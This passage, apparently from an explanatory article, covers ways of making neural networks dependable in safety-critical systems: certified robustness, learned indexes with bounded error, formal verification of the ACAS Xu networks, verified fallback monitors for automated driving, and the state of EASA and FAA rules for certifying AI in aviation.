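Some defences come with a proof. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, the network classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, no change to the image below a certain size can alter it, except for a small chance of error from the sampling. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method guaranteed a correct answer for 49% of the test images against changes of total size 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, moves each one by about 0.0013, or a third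 of one brightness level in an ordinary digital image.

These weaknesses matter most where someone gains from causing a mistake. Nobody is likely to attack a network that sorts family photos, but criminals can profit from fooling one that screens payments for fraud. Self-driving cars are somewhere in between, because a vandal could put a misleading sticker on a road sign but could also just remove the sign.

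### Designs that depend less on the network

A network can be useful even when nobody can guarantee its answers, if the rest of the system limits the harm a wrong answer can do. A database index, for example, uses a key, such as a customer number, to find a record in a sorted list. In *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2018), Kraska, Beutel and colleagues trained models to predict a key's position in the list. *Software 2.0* cites their result that this was up to 70% faster than a conventional index and used about a tenth of the memory.

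The predictions are often slightly wrong, but the error has a known limit. All the stored keys are available in advance, so the database can run the model on every one and record its largest error. Suppose there are a million keys and no prediction is off by more than 100 positions. The database then has to search only 201 positions to find a stored key, which takes at most eight comparisons by repeated halving, compared with 20 for the whole list.

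The exact search finds the right record even if the model's guess is poor, but it takes longer. If the largest error is too big, the database can use a conventional index for that part of the data. When someone adds records, the database has to update the error limit, and a search for a key that isn't stored may need a wider range. The guarantee is possible because the list of keys is finite and known, whereas no one can list everything a car's camera might see.

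For some small networks, engineers can prove properties that hold for every input in a range. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its original design stored advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and recommends a left turn, a right turn or no turn.

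Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined these networks with a program called Reluplex. Each network has 300 units, which either output zero or, when active, pass on their input. If we know which units are active, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a solver can check whether any input in a given range leads to forbidden advice. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active units, far too many to check separately, but Reluplex can rule out huge numbers of them together.

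The researchers proved, for example, that most of the networks would never report the way as clear when another aircraft was close, straight ahead and approaching. When they checked another requirement, Reluplex found an input that testing might have missed, for which one network gave the wrong advice.

Such proofs work well for ACAS Xu because its inputs are few and have clear meanings. An engineer can define "close and straight ahead" exactly by distance and angle, but nobody can define by pixels which images contain a child. As with ordinary programs, a proof shows only that the network meets its specification, which may be flawed. Proving that the network gives the required advice doesn't prove that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision.

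Engineers can also let a complicated controller run but keep a simple, verified one ready to take over. Lui Sha described this approach in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Suppose a network drives a car at speed v towards a stationary obstacle, and a monitor checks the distance every t seconds. If the brakes slow the car at a rate b, the monitor has to take over unless the distance is greater than

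vt + v²/(2b)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with a monitor that checks ten times a second and brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second squared, needs about 35 metres to stop. While every obstacle is farther away than that, the network can make any mistake except speeding up between checks, and the car will still be able to stop. Engineers therefore have to verify the monitor and the brakes but not the network.

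However, the monitor needs an accurate distance. If a second network estimates it from a camera image, the system depends on a network again, so a radar or laser measurement is safer. The monitor also needs a safe action to trigger. Stopping is usually safe for a car, except on a railway crossing, but an aircraft has to keep flying.

A human driver is a weaker backup than it may seem. According to IIHS, supervising a partly automated car is so monotonous that drivers' attention fades, and many trust the technology too much. As a result, they may not be watching the road when they need to take over.

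### What do aviation regulators accept?

Aviation regulators have long expected manufacturers to trace a program's behavior to written requirements and show by testing that it meets each one. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that high accuracy alone doesn't satisfy this standard, and that engineers must also establish where a model stops working well and show that its limits don't create an unacceptable risk. The usual tracing doesn't work for a network because no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. In *Technical Discipline*, which describes its machine learning research, the FAA accepts that assurance of such systems cannot rely on traditional methods.

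In a September 2026 paper for other regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposes that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if others fully and independently verify its output. An engineer could then use a model to draft software, as long as the software passed the normal checks. If people relied on the output in a safety-related activity without such checks, the tool itself would need approval, and the requirements would become stricter as the risk increased.

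EASA classifies AI in aviation operations by the human's role. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system can act under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no human involvement. The agency published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover Levels 1 and 2 and leave generative AI and reinforcement learning for later.

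These rules were not yet in force in September 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA still had to respond to public comments, and that a second proposal would adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. For Level 3, EASA has only a concept paper, which it opened for comment in June 2026.

The industry's technical standard is also late. In August 2025, the joint committee writing it aimed to publish in June 2026, according to slides from the two standards bodies involved, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025). EUROCAE has since listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

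The product closest to approval seems to be a camera system for spotting other aircraft, made by the Swiss company Daedalean. AIN (2025) reports that the company was seeking approval from the FAA and EASA at design assurance level C. Level C, two levels below the strictest, is for equipment whose failure could injure people on board but would not normally kill them. AOPA, an American pilots' association, wrote in October 2025 that regulators had not yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. EASA's September 2026 paper describes guidance, research and proposed rules, but no certified product.
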